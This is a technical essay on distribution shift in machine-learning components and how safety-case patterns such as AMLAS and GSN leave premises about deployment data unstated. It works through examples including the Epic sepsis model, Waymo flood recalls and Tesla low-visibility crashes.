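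In medicine the effect is often the opposite, because acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses a model that predicts patients' risk of dying, and a high prediction can change what the clinical team does. Suppose such a model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would die under ordinary care. Doctors treat all 100 more intensively, and 20 die. The measured positive predictive value is 20%, although the model was right about the risk under ordinary care and a test on past records would have given 60%. This concept shift begins on the first day of use, and past records can't show it because they date from before anyone acted on the model's outputs.

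Retraining on the new outcomes would make matters worse. The model would learn that these patients are at low risk, doctors would return them to ordinary care, and 60 would die. *Actions Have Consequences* cites earlier research in which naive updating degraded models this way.

Sometimes the inputs change as well. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes feedback loops in which a prediction makes similar inputs more or less common later. For instance, a spammer whose message gets past a filter will send more like it.

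None of this affects the stop-sign component's labels, because braking does not change whether there was a sign at the junction. Nor does it affect a component that detects disease already present in a scan. For predictions of future events, developers can define y as the outcome under ordinary care and measure it while the component runs without anyone seeing its outputs. Once doctors act on the outputs, routine records no longer contain that outcome for patients whose treatment changes as a result.

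## Seasonal, geographic, sensor and population changes

People who run a system usually describe a change by its cause, such as winter weather or a new hospital. This rarely identifies the type of shift, because one cause can change P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) together. If developers have labelled data from before and after the change, they can estimate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the change in P(x) and how much from the change in P(y|x).

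### Dividing a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare a model's error rates over the kinds of input that are common both before and after the change. They call this mix of inputs the shared distribution:

P_shared(x) is proportional to P_test(x) · P_use(x) / [P_test(x) + P_use(x)].

(They write of a training distribution, but measure performance on it with held-out data, so it corresponds to the test distribution.)

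The stop-sign component is wrong on 1% of daytime pictures and 6% of night pictures. Winter again raises the share of night pictures from 10% to 50%, but this time a new law also makes a sign that lights up only at night count as a stop sign. This sign appears in 2% of night pictures. The component reports "no stop sign" for all of them, which was correct before the law, so its error rate at night rises to 8%.

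1. Measure the error rate on labelled pictures from the test and from winter. Here the rates are 1.5% and 4.5%.
2. As in importance weighting, train a second classifier to tell test pictures from winter pictures. With equal numbers of each, a good one gives a night picture an 83% probability of coming from winter, and a daytime picture 36%.
3. Weight each test picture by its probability of coming from winter, and each winter picture by its probability of coming from the test. Both sets then have the same mix, 79% day and 21% night.
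4. Calculate the weighted error rate of each set. It is 2.03% for the test pictures and 2.44% for the winter pictures.
5. Put the four rates in order and subtract each from the next.

| Inputs | Correct outputs | Error rate | Change | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test mix | Before the law | 1.50% | | |
| Shared mix | Before the law | 2.03% | +0.53 | P(x): harder inputs that the test covered well |
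| Shared mix | After the law | 2.44% | +0.41 | P(y∣x) |
| Winter mix | After the law | 4.50% | +2.06 | P(x): inputs that were rare or absent in the test |

The weights are probabilities, so none can exceed 1, and so a few rare pictures can't dominate the result as they can with density ratios.

But the method understates the effect of the law. Without it, the winter error rate would have been 3.5%, so the law added one percentage point, of which the table attributes only 0.41 to P(y|x). The other 0.59 points end up in the last row because night pictures make up half of winter driving but only 21% of the shared mix. The last term can therefore hide concept shift that mostly affects inputs the test barely covered. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the two P(x) terms is somewhat arbitrary, though they found that other definitions of the shared distribution led to much the same conclusions.

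The method also needs labeled data from deployment, so it can explain a drop in performance but not predict one. It works only for metrics that are averages over all inputs, which excludes the F1 score. It also reveals little about a miss rate. For example, if developers keep only pictures that contain a stop sign, the correct output is always "stop sign", so P(y|x) cannot change and the method attributes the whole difference to P(x).

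### Another state, another age group

Cai and colleagues applied the method to models that use 2018 US census data to predict whether a person has a job. The table gives the three parts of each drop, in percentage points. The "before" figures in the last two rows are calculated from the other columns.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | P(x), well covered | P(y∣x) | P(x), rare or new |
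|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 70% | 61% | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, to the general population | about 83% | 66% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25, to the general population | about 76% | 69% | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In the move to Maryland, P(y|x) accounts for 6.3 points, or three quarters of the drop, with a standard error of about one point. The cause is known because Cai and colleagues created it by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, which affects whether they have a job. When the model was retrained on West Virginia's data with education included, it reached 70% in Maryland. If education had been an input from the start, the same difference between the states would have been a difference in P(x). Whether a move to another state counts as covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends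 on which variables the developers recorded.

Both age cases are covariate shift, since the data were selected by age alone, but they have very different implications for a safety argument. In the milder case, the old data included people of every age, so importance weighting could in principle have predicted the drop from old test results. Reweighting the training data and fitting a new model raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. In the more severe case, the old data contained nobody over 25, so no weighting could have predicted the 17-point drop, even though P(y|x) had not changed.

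Other census comparisons also suggest that more than P(x) changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a model trained to predict public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and then used in Louisiana, and found that changes in both inputs and outcomes affected accuracy within subgroups. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) tried to repair several models by reweighting for covariate shift, which recovered at most 15% of the lost performance and sometimes reduced performance further. The paper concludes that covariate or label shift alone cannot explain the losses, but it also suggests that the samples were too small for the reweighting to work, which weakens that inference. Better evidence is that, in one of its settings, correcting the model for just six features recovered the entire loss.

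### Newer satellite images

Cai and colleagues also studied models that classify land use from satellite images. The old images date from before 2013 and the new ones from 2016 or later, and the mix of world regions also differs. Whole images are hard to compare directly, so the team replaced x with the features that a neural network computes just before its output.

They compared a network trained in the ordinary way with one given domain-adversarial training, which also uses unlabelled new images and pushes the network towards features that look the same for old and new images. The table breaks down each network's loss of accuracy, in percentage points.

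| Training | Features, well covered | Correct output for given features | Features, rare or new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

The images and their correct labels are the same in both rows. The whole loss counts as a change in the inputs with ordinary training, but three quarters of it counts as a change in the correct output with domain-adversarial training. This is probably because the adversarial network gave similar features to old and new images from different classes. It was no more accurate on the new images than the ordinary network.

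An author who names a shift's type therefore has to say whether x means the pixels, a network's features or a few recorded variables. The choice also affects monitoring. A check that compares the features of old and new images would be less likely to raise an alarm for the adversarial network, even though that network's accuracy fell by almost as much.

### A new hospital

Medical papers often report that a model performs worse at a new hospital and list several possible reasons. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which predicts deaths in neurological intensive care, attributes its model's lower performance on another database to differences in hospital systems, coding, case mix and measurement patterns. Together, these differences could produce every type of shift. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*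 lists a model whose AUROC fell from 0.86 on its developers' data to 0.75 elsewhere, and gives case mix as the reason. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Pure label shift changes how common the condition is but not the distribution of scores among patients with or without it, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Case mix therefore could not explain the fall if it meant only that sepsis was rarer or more common.

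*Who experiences large model decay and why?* describes a drop in accuracy whose cause researchers confirmed. A model used 27 features to predict which patients would return to hospital, with data from two hospitals (7,468 and 6,515 records). The paper's method found a subgroup, 41.8% of the new hospital's data, in which accuracy fell by 15.4%, and attributed the drop to covariate shift. The researchers then checked how the data had been extracted and found that the hospitals computed one feature, about patients' encounters, differently. After they corrected it, differences in the inputs no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup.

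As with the Celsius and Fahrenheit readings, the same recorded value meant different things in the two hospitals, so reweighting would have been the wrong fix. The corrected result suggests that any remaining differences between the hospitals' patients did little harm to performance, although finding no significant drop does not rule out a small one.

#### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff which patients may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at one large academic centre the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model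 of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models, not only the one for sepsis, had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside evaluations than in Epic's own.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the first version's poor results. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it partly relied on doctors having already suspected an infection. Another is that its outcome labels did not come from clinical criteria. Any part of the drop in performance that occurs because the developer and a hospital define sepsis differently is concept shift.

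Their own study covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025, with the same definition of sepsis throughout. All four had switched to the second version, for which Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, but they still calculated the first version's scores in the background. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Local fine-tuning began with the second version, so all four presumably ran the same first version. Differences in how common sepsis was could not have produced that range, and the narrow confidence intervals make chance an unlikely explanation, so P(x|y) must have differed among the hospitals.

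The table shows the second version's results. The threshold at each site is the one that finds 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
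| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Epic's sepsis model did not always perform worse at a new hospital. Its AUROC was above Epic's reported range at Emory and MetroHealth, within it in Oregon and just below it in Michigan. Correcting for prevalence alone can also give a badly wrong positive predictive value. Combining Michigan's sensitivity and specificity with MetroHealth's sepsis rate gives a value of 6%, but the actual value was 20% because specificity was much higher at MetroHealth.

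These differences come from the models as well as the patients. Each health system fine-tuned the model on its own records before using it, so the table compares four versions of the model in four populations. Wong and colleagues say they cannot assess the model without fine-tuning. The results also don't show that a fifth hospital could copy a threshold from one of these four.

Wong and colleagues think the model detects sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital. This would be a spectrum effect, and it fits the higher AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth. They also note that the two systems with lower AUROCs were specialist centres with more complex patients. Both explanations are plausible, but four systems that differ in many ways are too few to separate them.

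Hospitals also differ in how quickly they get a blood count, and the second version cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without one. The study therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count. They made up 30.1% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60% to 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. A slower laboratory can thus raise the miss rate even if the patients and the model stay the same.

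The labels also depend on local practice. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so two hospitals with different habits could label the same patient differently. An alert might also lead doctors to order the culture and antibiotics, and it would then be more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the hospitals introduced the second version, which is some evidence that this effect was small.

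### Floods and closed lanes

US records on automated vehicles describe individual failures in detail but don't give failure rates before and after a change. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that a creek in San Antonio swept the car away, and that another Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all had the defect.

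The car had detected the water, so the bad weather had not kept it from seeing the hazard. A test figure for how often it detects flooded roads could have remained correct, but a figure for how often it responds safely would not have covered this case. For the whole vehicle, the change looks like covariate shift, because the storm made floods more common but the software would probably have responded to a flood the same way before it. This is an inference, since the filing leaves its field for the cause blank.

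Hodge and colleagues distinguish between conditions outside an operational design domain and conditions inside it that the development data barely cover. The flood seems to be the second kind, because only afterwards did Waymo change its approved scope of operation to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. Averages over all driving are unlikely to reveal such a gap. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites company data from 170 million driverless miles, according to which Waymo is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That figure could be correct and still provide almost no evidence about safety on flooded roads, which make up a tiny share of those miles.

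Waymo first responded by changing the deployment distribution and left changes to the driving software for later. It used weather controls and altered maps to keep its cars away from likely floods. If this works, a failure rate measured on dry roads describes the fleet's driving better than before, but the safety argument now depends on Waymo predicting where floods will occur.

Waymo did the same in another recall, of 3,871 units whose software could drive into closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported in November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

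The type of shift in such cases depends on the system's input. Closing a lane changes whether a car may drive there but not the lane's position, so it is a concept shift for software that relies only on a stored map. If the software uses a camera that can see the cones, images of closed lanes are unusual but the correct output for them hasn't changed, so an increase in closures is a covariate shift.

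### Glare, fog and a missing radar

NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), handles poor visibility. It opened the investigation in October 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. The system is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA as saying that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. The system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

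As with the blurred stop signs, thin fog that leaves the vehicle ahead visible is covariate shift, but glare or thick fog that hides the vehicle can change P(y|x). The warning system instead has to recognise when a picture is too poor to use. For this task, the correct output for a grey picture is always "warn the driver", so more fog is covariate shift.

In mid-2021, according to Just Auto, Tesla began to replace its cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced the warning system as part of that change. Radar can detect a stopped car in fog too thick for a camera to distinguish the car from an empty road. Removing radar takes a variable out of the input x, so test results from cars with radar cannot establish the failure rate of cars without it.

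The crash records do not show how much of the risk came from the missing radar, because they contain no comparison with similar cars that still used it. The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA is examining six more that may be related, and believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). To calculate how much fog or glare raises the crash rate, investigators would need a complete count of crashes in those conditions and in clear weather, and the distance driven in each.

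## Where safety arguments leave the premises unstated

GSN lets an author leave the stationarity premise without support. The premise can sit in four places:

- A word in a goal. An author who writes that the test data are "representative", "relevant" or "sufficient" need not say in what respect, or how closely they match the data in use.
- A context element. "Public roads in Germany" limits the scope of a claim, and the notation requires no evidence that the description is complete or will stay true.
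- An assumption. The premise is visible, but the author offers nothing in its support.
- The arrow from the evidence to the goal. The author attaches a test report to a claim about use and writes nothing about why the report bears on the claim.

An assumption does the least harm, because a reviewer can see it and challenge it. An arrow gives the reviewer nothing to read.

### The AMLAS patterns

AMLAS divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages, from defining its scope to deploying it, each with its own argument pattern. Paterson and colleagues report its use in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds on such patterns for the object detector of an automated parking system. The table lists the elements that contain a premise about distributions.

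| Element | What it states | Premise about distributions | Where the premise sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1.1 | A description of the operating environment | Conditions in use are those described, in the proportions behind the test result | Context |
| G3.4 | The data meet the relevance requirements | Each kind of object looks the same in the data as in use | A word |
| G3.5 | The data meet the completeness requirements | The data cover every condition that affects the component | A word |
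| G3.6 | The data meet the accuracy requirements | The labels follow the rules that apply in use | A word |
| G3.7 | The data meet the balance requirements | The class shares in the data need not match those in use | A word |
| G5.9 | The test data are sufficient to verify the requirement in the operating context | The test result holds in use | A word |
| G5.6 | The test platform is sufficiently representative of the operational one | The component receives and processes the same inputs in the vehicle as in the test | A word |
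| G6.4 | The developers will acceptably manage any violation of a deployment assumption | They have listed the assumptions that matter and will notice when one fails | Assumptions, in a log |

Paterson and colleagues recognise the problem with C1.1 and say that a complete description of an open environment is particularly challenging to write. They suggest that authors may need a separate argument to justify confidence in each context, but they leave those arguments out of the pattern to keep the diagram clear.

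G5.9 makes the link from the test results to the requirement explicit. This improves on the first version of the method, in which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) left the justification of the test data to a log. But "sufficient" can mean that the data contain enough difficult cases or that they have the same mix of cases as occurs on the road, and a test set can have either property without the other.

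Hawkins and colleagues also included G5.6 but did not develop it. In the 2025 example, the developers rerun their tests on the vehicle's own computer because it needs a compressed version of the model, which may be less accurate. The reruns support G5.6 for the computer but not for the camera.

### German pictures for British roads

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the patterns with a component that detects traffic signs. Its main safety requirement is to detect and correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres of the vehicle.

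The requirement depends on how common stop signs are. The engineers derive it by dividing the permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles by the number of signs they expect in that distance. On roads with more signs than they expected, a vehicle that meets the requirement can exceed the permitted number of misses. The only assumption in the first-stage pattern is that the system safety process has identified the right requirements, which depends on the expected number of signs without stating it.

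The 95% is also an average over frames, so the component can meet the requirement and still miss the same 5% of signs in every frame, perhaps those on dark, wet roads. The vehicle would then never detect those signs, whereas if the misses were scattered among the frames, it would have many other chances to detect each sign.

The example has five data requirements. The table shows how its developers meet them and what they leave open.

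| Requirement | How the developers meet it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures are representative of those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera, with comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the component makes the same errors with both cameras |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Pictures from Germany, without the signs that do not apply in the UK | Whether signs look the same in British surroundings |
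| Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained labellers and random checks | Whether the labels are correct under British rules |
| Equal numbers of each sign in the highway code | Merging rare wildlife signs into one class and discarding surplus speed signs | How common each sign is in use |
| Every viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Synthetic pictures to make up a shortage of heavy rain | How common each combination is, and whether synthetic rain looks like real rain |

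Removing the irrelevant signs selects the data by label. This changes which signs are in the data but leaves P(x|y) as it was in Germany, so the images still show German junctions, German street furniture and traffic on the right.

The removal can also leave a concept shift in place. A red circle with "30" in it occurs in both countries, so the developers would keep it, but it means 30 km/h in Germany and 30 mph in the UK. The correct output for this sign therefore changes from 30 to 48 if the output is a speed in km/h, but stays at 30 if the output is just the number on the sign.

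Pure label shift leaves a miss rate unchanged, so measuring it on equal class sizes does no harm. But Paterson and colleagues translate their safety requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score combines sensitivity, the accuracy of the boxes and precision (positive predictive value), and precision depends on class shares. Suppose a balanced data set has 50 kinds of sign, so stop signs make up 2% of it, but only 0.1% of frames on the road contain one. A component that finds 95% of stop signs and raises a false alarm in 1% of other frames has a precision of 66% on the balanced data and 9% on the road. Mean average precision combines precision at many alarm thresholds, so it would fall by a different amount, but a score of 0.90 on balanced data is not evidence of 0.90 in use.

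The list of conditions similarly defines an operational design domain but omits the operational profile, which is how often each combination of conditions occurs. It gives three or four levels for each of six features, such as rain, fog and glare, which makes 1,728 combinations before the developers exclude the impossible ones. An undamaged, unobstructed sign in dry, clear, normal light is only one of these combinations, though it may account for most driving.

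### Tests made of hard cases

AMLAS keeps a separate set of verification data, hidden from the model's developers, for the final test. Paterson and colleagues want this set to be challenging, and expect it to over-represent realistic cases likely to cause problems. In their example, the testers add pictures from the extremes of each condition and combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. They write that the set need not be balanced or complete, but in their data pattern they claim both properties for all the data sets, including this one.

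Testing on a set with extra difficult frames is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate on that set is not the rate in use. Suppose half the test frames are difficult, and the component misses the sign in 12% of those and 1% of the rest. Its miss rate in the test is 6.5%, which fails the requirement. If only 2% of frames on the road are difficult, its miss rate there is about 1.2%.

Testers can treat that error as being on the safe side only if they have chosen the cases where the component does badly. Paterson and colleagues' testers choose cases known to be hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, but a new component may have other weaknesses. In the next example, which uses invented figures, the developers have trained their component on plenty of fog, but it does badly when leaves cast patches of shade on a sign.

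| Frames | Share in the verification data | Share in use | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, low light or a partly hidden sign | 60% | 5% | 4% |
| Clear, sign in patchy shade | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Other clear frames | 35% | 55% | 1% |

The component's miss rate is 3.35% in a deliberately difficult test and 5.55% on ordinary roads, so it passes the test but fails in use.

Importance weighting would correct the figure, provided the miss rate within each row stays the same in use. But it needs the third column, which no document in the AMLAS process has to contain. The process produces three data sets, for development, internal testing and verification, and Paterson and colleagues do not require any of them to be a random sample of the inputs the system receives in use.

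One claim in the example, that the component is robust to fog, requires weaker assumptions. The developers add simulated fog to the verification pictures and find the thickness, 0.5 on an artificial scale, beyond which the component no longer meets its requirement. If normal operation never brings thicker fog, they may argue that the component is robust enough. They therefore need to know how thick fog gets, but not how often it occurs. They still need evidence that the simulated fog resembles real fog and that the verification pictures resemble British roads.

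### Class shares and labelling rules

At the deployment stage, developers following AMLAS keep a log of assumptions whose failure could make the component unsafe. Paterson and colleagues include assumptions about the hardware, the type of sensors, the software libraries, and the "input distribution likely to be encountered by the model in operation". The 2021 guidance had a log of the model's erroneous behaviour at this stage, so the later version is the first with a dedicated log for assumptions, including the one about P(x).

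The list covers only P(x) and omits class shares and labelling rules. An author who assumed that both P(x) and P(y|x) stay the same could leave out class shares, because those two determine them, but the list doesn't include P(y|x). After a new law about signs, the component can begin to miss signs while every logged assumption about the inputs remains true.

Other parts of the method come closer. The accuracy requirements cover labelling, but they concern the quality of the data sets, not whether the same rules will apply in use. Paterson and colleagues also ask for "offline monitoring" of wider changes in the operating and organisational environment. They mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use in clinics revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed. Such monitoring might well detect a change in the law, but Paterson and colleagues present it as a check on whether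 the safety requirements are still suitable, not on whether an old test result still applies.

In a broader example, Hawkins and colleagues say that developers who use US hospital data for a UK prognosis system should state how demographics, policies and equipment differ between the countries and how this affects the validity of the data. Differences in demographics can change P(x) and P(y), and differences in policy can change P(y|x). But the guidance offers its examples for clarification, not as requirements.

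G6.4, the goal about managing violations, has little support. The deployment pattern includes a validation report on the hardware and software, an integration test plan and the results of those tests, all of which exist before the component enters service. Paterson and colleagues suggest that the assumptions log can serve as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete. The log can show that every listed assumption has a monitor, but not that the list is complete. One of the open questions they list is how to ensure that verification evidence remains valid throughout a system's life.

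### The argument in a published study

Most machine-learning studies contain no safety case, but readers can often reconstruct the safety argument that a study implies. *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) reconstructs such an argument in GSN for a system described by De Fauw and colleagues in 2018. In that system, one neural network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to recommend one of four levels of referral, including urgent.

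The developers trained the second network on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients and tested it on 997 patients. Using the scans alone, it matched the two best of eight human experts and did better than the other six. When the experts could also see clinical notes and photographs of the retina, it matched the best five.

In the reconstruction, these results support the claim that the network "achieves or exceeds expert performance". The training, validation and test data appear as context, along with the experts' years of experience and the source of the correct diagnoses. Several premises are missing from the diagrams:

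- No element connects the 997 test patients with the patients whom the system would see in use.
- The data come from patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Picardi and Habli write in their text that the claims apply only there, "with no evidence for generalisation", but this limit does not appear in either of the two diagrams of the argument.
- The correct referral for each patient comes from a review of clinical records. It therefore depends on what counts as urgent, which another health service might define differently.
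- One goal is that the tissue maps do not depend on the scanner. The evidence comes from two models of scanner, both of which also supplied training data, so it doesn't show how the system would perform with a third.

The training patients had been referred with symptoms. If opticians used the system to screen customers without symptoms, disease would be rarer and probably milder, so both label shift and a spectrum effect would be likely. Nothing in the diagrams rules out such use.

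Picardi and Habli argue that drawing the diagram prompts reviewers to ask whether the data are relevant. They end with a draft pattern for such arguments that includes the setting as a separate element. Their case concerns diagnostic performance and, as they note, does not directly address patient safety.

### Putting words on the arrow

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, mark six points in a GSN pattern at which anyone writing a safety argument must supply a further argument to justify the step from evidence to goal. One of these further arguments must show both that the test data can expose faults in the component and that they are representative of the input domain. Another must show that the test results can be extrapolated to the whole domain, even when nobody knows what causes the failures.

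The two claims about the sample are in tension, as the verification data in AMLAS show. A set full of rare, difficult cases is better than a random sample for exposing faults but worse for estimating a rate. Burton and colleagues observe that a representative set may lack rare but critical cases. Developers who need to expose faults and estimate a rate may need two test sets, or one large set with known weights.

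They also write the performance claim as a contract. If an input meets a set of assumptions A, the component's output should meet a guarantee G, and the probability of this must exceed a required level:

P(G holds | A holds) > required level.

The assumption A is a condition on each input separately, such as a limit on how much of a pedestrian is hidden. It determines which inputs count but not how often each occurs, so the probability has no definite value without a distribution over those inputs. A contract that assumes only the operational design domain could hold in summer and fail in the wet, dark season of the earlier example. Burton and colleagues offer their formulas to stimulate discussion, not as a complete model, so others still need to fill this gap.

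They tested their approach on a pedestrian detector. They looked for parts of the network that respond to legs, then covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian in 383 pictures from Munich. The ten parts they report were active for 80% to 85% of the uncovered pedestrians and 5% to 25% of the covered ones. They conclude that test results alone would not have revealed this reliance on the lower body. If the network does rely on it, its miss rate could be higher on a street with more parked cars than in the test set. But they measured activity inside the network, not missed pedestrians, and in the picture they print, the network still detects the woman whose legs are covered.

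Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory. They use a different notation, called Claims, Argument, Evidence, which builds a case from five kinds of step. One is substitution, in which the author replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. A "side claim" then has to justify the replacement. The stop-sign argument fits this form:

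1. Top claim: in use, the component misses at most a share r of stop signs.
2. Claim that replaces it: the component misses at most a share r of stop signs drawn from the test distribution.
3. Side claim: the miss rate in use is no higher than on the test distribution.

The side claim states the stationarity premise separately and makes it no stronger than the argument needs, since the two distributions may differ as long as the miss rate does not rise. However, Bloomfield and colleagues say they often leave side claims out of their own templates "for conciseness", though a real case would need them in detail. A claim that an author asserts without justification becomes an assumption.

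They also ask authors to look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a report of missed signs in service. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. The fact that all the test pictures date from summer, for example, undercuts a claim about the whole year without showing that the component fails in winter. Searching for undercutting defeaters is a practical way to find a hidden stationarity premise, because an author who can't think of the premise may still think of a way the test pictures were unusual.

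A formal check can miss an unstated premise. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), the standard UL 4600 counts an argument as valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence rests on factual, objective data. A correct test report is still factual when the vehicle drives in conditions the tests did not cover, so whether the check catches the missing premise depends on how strictly the assessor interprets "supports".

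### Whether the context already limits the claim

A defender of current practice could reply that nothing is missing. The top goal in AMLAS is a claim of safety only "in the defined environment", and C1.1 defines that environment. If a vehicle is driven elsewhere, the claim stops applying rather than becoming false, just as a bridge's weight limit does not imply that the bridge can hold a heavier lorry.

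For some claims this is a good answer. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector intended only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it becomes too dark, so the system enforces the context while it runs. Picardi and Habli restrict their argument to Moorfields, so another hospital cannot cite it without adding its own evidence.

The answer fails for averages, which include most failure rates. In the wet, dark season, the vehicle's miss rate more than doubles even though it never leaves its defined environment. After a new law about signs, the vehicle is still on public roads in the same country. In both cases the claim becomes false while the stated context still holds, so the context did not limit the claim enough.

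An author could state the premise by adding to the context how often each condition and each class occurs, and the rules that determine the correct outputs. This would make the premise easier to find and limit the claim to the conditions to which the evidence applies. But the safety case is supposed to justify a manufacturer's decision to put the vehicle on real roads, so it still needs evidence that those roads fit the description and will continue to fit it.

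Patterns are templates, and some finished safety cases may contain the arguments that a template omits for clarity. Manufacturers rarely publish complete safety cases, so the patterns and the retinal study show how easily the premise can be left out, but not how often it is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still leaves the remedy to future frameworks, which would connect each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid, and would record during operation whether those assumptions still hold.

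## How to state the premises

An author can quantify a premise about distributions and include it in the calculation of the failure rate. Kläs and colleagues do this for the premise that nobody uses the component outside its intended scope. In their example, the scope is public streets in Germany, and the component may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs, with 99.99% confidence.

### Use outside the scope

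Let p be the upper bound on the miss rate from the test, and q the probability that a stop sign the component meets lies outside the scope. Then

miss rate in use = (1 − q) × miss rate inside the scope + q × miss rate outside it.

The miss rate inside the scope is at most p. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component misses every sign there. This gives

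miss rate in use ≤ p(1 − q) + q.

If q is zero, the tested bound p must be at most 0.002. In a test on 100,000 pictures of stop signs, that allows fewer than 149 misses. If q is 0.0005, a quarter of the permitted failures is allotted to use outside the scope, so p must be at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. The same test then allows about 105 misses.

They are equally pessimistic about wrong labels, assuming that each one hides a miss. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the true miss rate can be 0.1 percentage points higher than the measured one. With q at zero, the test then allows fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149.

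Measures during operation can recover some of this margin. In the example, the component would miss about 200 of the 100,000 signs, and its warnings catch 85 of these misses, which supports a catch rate of at least about 30% at 99.99% confidence. Driving abroad makes up half of the use outside the scope, and satellite positioning detects 99% of that driving.

| Included in the calculation | Tested bound needed, correct labels | Tested bound needed, 0.1% wrong labels |
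|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| The same, with warnings | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The same, with warnings and positioning | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The test and the catch rate each have 99.99% confidence, so an author can claim only 99.98% confidence in both together, and less if q is also uncertain.

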